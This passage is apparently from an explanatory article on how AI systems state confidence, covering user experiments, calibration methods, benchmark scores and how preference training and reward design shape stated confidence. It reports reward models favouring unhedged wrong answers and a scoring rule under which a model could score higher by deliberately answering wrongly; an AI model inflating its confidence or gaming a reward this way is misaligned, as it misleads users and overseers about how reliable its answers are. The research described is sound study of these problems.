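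Participants used the differences in confidence. The AI that was right 55% of the time helped them more than three AIs that were right 66% of the time but had lower discrimination, for the same reason that Ben was more useful than Anna. But as discrimination rose from 0.50 to 0.99, participants with the 66%-accurate AIs gained 11 points, while the ideal judge gained 16. The comparison is rough because participants could also use changes in their own confidence, which the ideal judge in this example doesn't have. That may be how they slightly outperformed it in two rows.

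Li and Steyvers' later experiment suggests a similar shortfall. Their formula uses w for how strongly a person responds to differences in the AI's confidence. In the three versions where higher confidence meant higher accuracy, w rose from about 0.5 to 2.8 over 50 trials. A person who used the AI's confidence perfectly would have a w of 8 (2 ÷ 0.5²), because on the log-odds scale the AI's confidence averaged 2 units higher for right answers than for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Careless answers would also lower w, so the estimate may understate how well participants understood the confidence figures.

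### Effects on users' own confidence

Displaying an AI's confidence may also affect how sure people are of their final decisions. In *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*, 458 people classified images with no AI advice, with advice alone, or with advice and a statement of the AI's certainty. Advice alone could make people more overconfident, but showing the AI's certainty reduced this effect.

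This fits the earlier suggestion that displaying a confidence figure could replace people's assumption that an AI that doesn't state its confidence is fairly sure. The figure might not help if the AI is overconfident, and people who feel less sure of a decision don't necessarily follow the AI less.

### How closely the AI results match

Most of these experiments had no human advisor for comparison. They can show that people follow an AI more at 80% confidence than at 60%, but not whether the same figures from a person would have had a larger or smaller effect. Chevrier and Massoni did compare AI and human advisors with stated confidence. Jones and colleagues compared them without confidence figures and found that participants trusted language models more than people (83% versus 65%).

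Many of the AIs were also simulations whose confidence levels the researchers chose, whereas a working system has to calculate its own. The table compares the main results with the predictions.

| Prediction | Human advisors | AI systems | Strength of match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence increases following | Without feedback, people gave confident advisors a weight of 0.93 and unsure ones 0.60 | Adoption rose from 40% to 70% as average confidence rose from 60% to 80% (Li and colleagues), but ratings barely changed (Warren and colleagues) | Strong for decisions when people have little else to go on |
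| It does so even when the answer is wrong | Pairs chose the more confident member's wrong answer 62% of the time | Wrong advice misled people more when confidence was high, in words (Fregosi and colleagues) and in numbers (Li and colleagues) | Strong |
| Visible errors reduce the effect of overconfidence | With free feedback, confidence had no reliable effect on influence | An overconfident AI lost its extra influence after feedback and a warning, but people then followed it too little (Li and colleagues) | Moderate, because this experiment combined feedback with a warning, and in the tests of feedback alone people had no answer of their own |
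| People overvalue average confidence and undervalue differences between answers | No direct test, because the advisors in the main experiment were artificial | People used differences between answers, but apparently less than they could have (Li and Steyvers) | Weak, because no other experiment tested both parts |

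## How machine probabilities differ from human confidence

An AI system's "90%" confidence may come from the scores it uses to choose an answer, from how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly, or from its reply when a user asks how sure it is. The method affects what the figure means and how far findings about human confidence apply to it.

### Where the number comes from

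A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog". It gives each category a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. These probabilities cover only those categories, so a classifier given a photograph of a fox still has to divide the 100% between "cat" and "dog", and it may put 95% on "dog".

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 100%. If A has a probability of 45%, B, C and D together have 45%, and all other tokens have 10%, the model's confidence in A is 45 ÷ 90, or 50%.

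A model's confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because the model could word the same answer in many ways. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe a method that avoids this problem by having the model answer first and then asking it whether that answer is true. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to "true" rather than "false".

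Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that token probabilities can mislead when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Once the reasoning has concluded that the answer is C, the model will almost certainly write C next, even if the reasoning is wrong. The high probability shows only that the letter follows from the reasoning.

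Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question ten times and count the matching answers, so eight matches give 80%. Steyvers and Peters compare this to a theory that people feel sure when the possible answers that come to mind agree. But a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it all ten times and score 100% on a wrong answer.

A user can also ask the model for a percentage. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this percentage is just more text, because models have learned how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. That may be too dismissive. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes research in which models computed their confidence while producing an answer and retrieved it when asked. This stored information helped explain the stated percentages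 beyond what token probabilities could explain.

Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities in the three models they compared. Both can be true because the first finding concerns discrimination and the second concerns calibration. The models Michael and colleagues compared had also usually reasoned in writing before answering, which can distort token probabilities.

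### Correcting the number from outside

Engineers can recalibrate a classifier without changing any of its answers. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a fixed number called the temperature. With two categories, only the difference between their scores matters:

probability of the higher-scoring category = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−difference ÷ temperature))

If a classifier's score for "cat" is 2.2 higher than its score for "dog" and the temperature is 1, the probability of "cat" is 90%. A temperature of 2 halves the difference to 1.1 and lowers the probability to 75%. "Cat" still has the higher score, so the classifier gives the same answer.

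| Score difference | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 99% | 90% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 75% |
| 1.1 | 75% | 63% |

Engineers choose the temperature using cases with known answers that they kept out of the training data. For example, if the classifier's "90%" answers are right 75% of the time, a temperature of 2 lowers the stated probability from 90% to 75%.

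With two categories, the correction also keeps the cases in the same order, from most to least certain, so it can't improve discrimination. For example, a temperature of about 2.6 would turn Anna's constant 90% into the correct 70%, but every answer would still have the same confidence.

A judge can similarly correct a person's confidence by mentally subtracting 15 points, but a human advisor who notices this may start adding 15 points. A classifier doesn't adjust its probabilities in response to the correction, and software can correct them before any user sees them.

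The table compares human and AI advisors on this and five other properties.

| Property | Human advisor | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure refers to | Usually the advisor's belief that the answer is right | Depends on the method: a listed category, a token, repeated agreement or a generated statement |
| Correction from outside | Each judge has to adjust, and the advisor may react | Software can adjust every figure before display |
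| Track record | Often short and known to few clients | One test can inform everyone who uses the same version |
| New kinds of case | Confidence changes too little with difficulty | Same tendency, and calibration training carries over only partly |
| Manner | Voice, movement and hesitation can reveal doubt | Length and speed may have little to do with accuracy |
| Cost of being wrong | May lose trust, pay or clients | None to the model in use, but training can penalize errors |

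### Stated confidence in recent models

Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models on six sets of questions, including trivia, law-school logic problems and reading comprehension. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern, called the hard-easy effect, because their confidence changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does.

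To vary difficulty precisely, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also gave the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real probability from US life tables. For the 1-year range, the models' average estimate was 34%, while the true figure was about 10%. For the 20-year range, their average estimate was 81%, while the true figure was 92%.

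Models designed to reason at length gave much more accurate confidence figures on this task. Their confidence averaged 53.5%, almost equal to their 54.2% chance of being right, while the other models averaged 66.5% confidence with a 52.8% chance. The other models also gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their replies, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. As with people's figures, a stated 85% may therefore be less precise than it looks.

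Brier scores vary widely among newer models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some needed calculation or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unanswerable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The table shows some of the scores, where lower is better.

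| Respondent | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Guessing at random and always saying 25% | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their actual chance of being right. But Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so language models aren't inevitably overconfident.

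The Brier score also rewards accuracy and discrimination, so these results don't measure calibration alone. The comparison with people is also weak because it includes only one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question.

### When the questions change

A model can keep some discrimination on an unfamiliar kind of problem even when its calibration is very poor. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model stated a probability for each problem, then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 problems that were already solved or badly formulated.

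The model's average stated chance of success on the other 87 problems was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have earned. But when a problem it solved was compared with one it didn't, the solved problem had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%).

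A mathematician could therefore use these percentages to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve. The estimate of discrimination is rough because there were only nine successes. The model also chose the problems, which probably made it look more overconfident, because a list of problems it rated above 50% will include many that it overrated. The same selection effect occurs when a client hires the most confident of several advisors. Finally, the percentages were forecasts of whether the model would find a solution, which may be harder to calibrate than confidence in a finished answer.

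Training can make models' stated confidence more accurate, but the improvement carries over only partly to new subjects. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) asked models each training question several times and measured how often the answers agreed. They then looked up how accurate answers with that level of agreement usually were, and trained the models to state that accuracy as their confidence.

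The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on three subjects together. To calculate calibration error, the researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Discrimination is on the same scale as before, where 0.5 means none and 1 means perfect.

| Test questions | Subject in training? | Calibration error before | After | Discrimination before | After |
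|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | Yes | 61 points | 4 points | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| School mathematics | Yes | 75 points | 6 points | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Trivia | Yes | 42 points | 8 points | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Common misconceptions | No | 10 points | 18 points | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Medicine | No | 23 points | 18 points | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Law | No | 33 points | 20 points | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Calibration improved greatly in the trained subjects and modestly in medicine and law, but it got worse on common misconceptions. Agreement may be a poor guide there, because a model can consistently repeat a popular error. Also training the model to compare its confidence on pairs of questions reduced calibration error to 15 points in both medicine and law. The error on misconceptions was 13 points, still higher than at the start.

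The researchers also trained models to state their raw level of agreement, without converting it to accuracy. Calibration error was 27 points larger on average, but discrimination was about the same. As with temperature scaling, the conversion corrected the size of the figures but did not make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### One record for many users

A person who works with a single human advisor sees few answers. After Anna had given 54 answers at "90% sure", a judge could estimate her accuracy only to within about 12 percentage points. A company that recorded 10,000 such answers from an AI system could estimate its accuracy to within about 1 point and share the result with every user.

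But the shared record may not fit a particular user's questions. Suppose a model says it is 90% sure of each of 1,000 answers. It is right on 95% of the 800 easy questions and 50% of the 200 hard ones, or 86% overall. The company could reasonably describe the model's confidence as well calibrated, yet a specialist who asks only the hard questions would get correct answers about half the time.

The record also applies to a particular model and setting. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse on the 200 questions than Google's older 2.5 models, so a newer version isn't necessarily better calibrated. This doesn't show that updates harm calibration, because Flash-Lite is also a small model, and smaller models generally did worse. GPT-5's score changed when only its reasoning effort was changed, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite research in which the wording of the request for a confidence figure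 also affected calibration.

### What readers infer from the wording

Most chatbot answers come without a percentage, so users have to judge the model's confidence from its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these judgments with the models' token probabilities. In their first set of experiments, 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They couldn't see the token probabilities.

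The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with discrimination between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for readers. Readers also had larger calibration errors than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Part of this overestimate may come from the researchers' decision to include many questions on which the models were unsure, so that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were right only about half the time. Readers who expected a normal mix of questions would have overestimated the models' accuracy on this set.

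Another 179 people read explanations that varied in wording and length. Their estimates fell when the text began with "I am not sure" and rose when it began with "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised estimates, somewhat as a confident manner does, but didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with only a statement of confidence.

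The researchers then selected the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's token probability, with "I am not sure" for low probabilities and "I am sure" for high ones. Readers' estimates for these responses were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Readers also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, but their accuracy didn't improve. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer when they recognized a doubtful one.

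People can treat an answer that doesn't mention confidence much like a confident one. In an experiment from *Relying on the Unreliable* by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), 25 people saw the opening words of an AI's answers to difficult questions about capital cities and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty, and about as often when it used a plain phrase such as "The answer is". When it expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

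A human advisor's manner can convey information that their words leave out. Colombatto and Fleming note that people reveal their confidence through response times, movements and tone of voice. A chatbot may reply slowly only because its servers are busy, even though the delay can look like the same kind of cue.

### Training on human preferences

Training may make language models more like human advisors than the differences described so far suggest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the answer they prefer from each pair. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The company then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer confident answers, the language model will learn to give them, much as advisors who compete for clients learn to sound sure.

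Zhou and colleagues found signs of this in a public reward model and the human choices it was trained on. The reward model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. In the human data, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.0% of rejected answers and 4.5% of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.9%) than in preferred ones (2.7%). People seem to have disliked doubt more than they liked emphatic certainty, as in the sports experiments where "I am not sure" counted against an advisor. The human data don't prove that the wording itself mattered, because hedged answers may have been worse in other ways.

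Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by adding different confidence scores to identical answers. Reward models consistently favored the version with the higher score, whether people had originally preferred or rejected the answer. The researchers also compared two language models before and after preference training. The models' stated confidence was spread more widely across the scale before training and concentrated at the top afterward.

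More recent reward models are still biased against hedged answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including one that led a widely used ranking. All five preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the right answer had the hedge, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

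A biased reward model doesn't necessarily make a language model overconfident, because companies can combine preference training with other methods. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* notes that models trained this way can state confidence that is better calibrated than their token probabilities, though still too high.

The comparison with clients also has limits. A human advisor can bluff to one client and be frank with another, while training can change how a model responds to millions of users at once. But a company can fix a reward model more easily than it can change its clients' tastes. Fein and colleagues found and removed a pattern in the reward models' internal activity that distinguished hedged from direct answers. The reward models then tended to prefer direct wording when they could identify the right answer and hedged wording when they couldn't.

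Leng and colleagues tried two other repairs. One taught the reward model to favor high confidence scores on answers people had preferred and low scores on answers they had rejected. The other left the reward model alone but adjusted its scores during training:

adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

The score in this formula does not depend on the model's stated confidence, which runs from 0 to 1. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points if the answer scores 1 point above the recent average and subtracts 0.8 points if it scores 1 point below. Both repairs improved calibration while largely preserving accuracy. But they still depend on the reward model's score, so a persuasive wrong answer could gain points for high confidence.

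### Making confident errors costly

The commitment account depends on advisors having something to lose, but a language model in use has nothing at stake. Telling a model that errors will be penalized seems to have little effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports a test of 11 leading models on mathematics, medicine and science questions. The researchers told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed them to decline to answer and asked them to maximize their expected score. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and declining scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. But the models rarely declined, whatever the penalty, and as it rose their expected scores soon fell below what they would have got by never answering.

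A penalty during training works better. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards right answers and ignores confidence. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier score from this reward:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 70% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.49 if it states 70% confidence, but 0.40 if it states 100%. Under the usual reward, it would average 0.70 either way, so the reward would not discourage exaggerated confidence.

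The penalty also needs an upper limit, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Some logarithmic scoring rules have none. Under one of these, a model with a 50% chance of being right would average about −0.19 even if it honestly stated 50% confidence. It would score higher, at 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. With the Brier score, the honest attempt averages 0.25, so the model does better by trying to answer correctly.

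Damani and colleagues found that their reward substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy high, including on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. The usual reward made calibration worse. But the new method requires questions with checkable answers, so it is easier to apply to mathematics than to advice about whether to change jobs.
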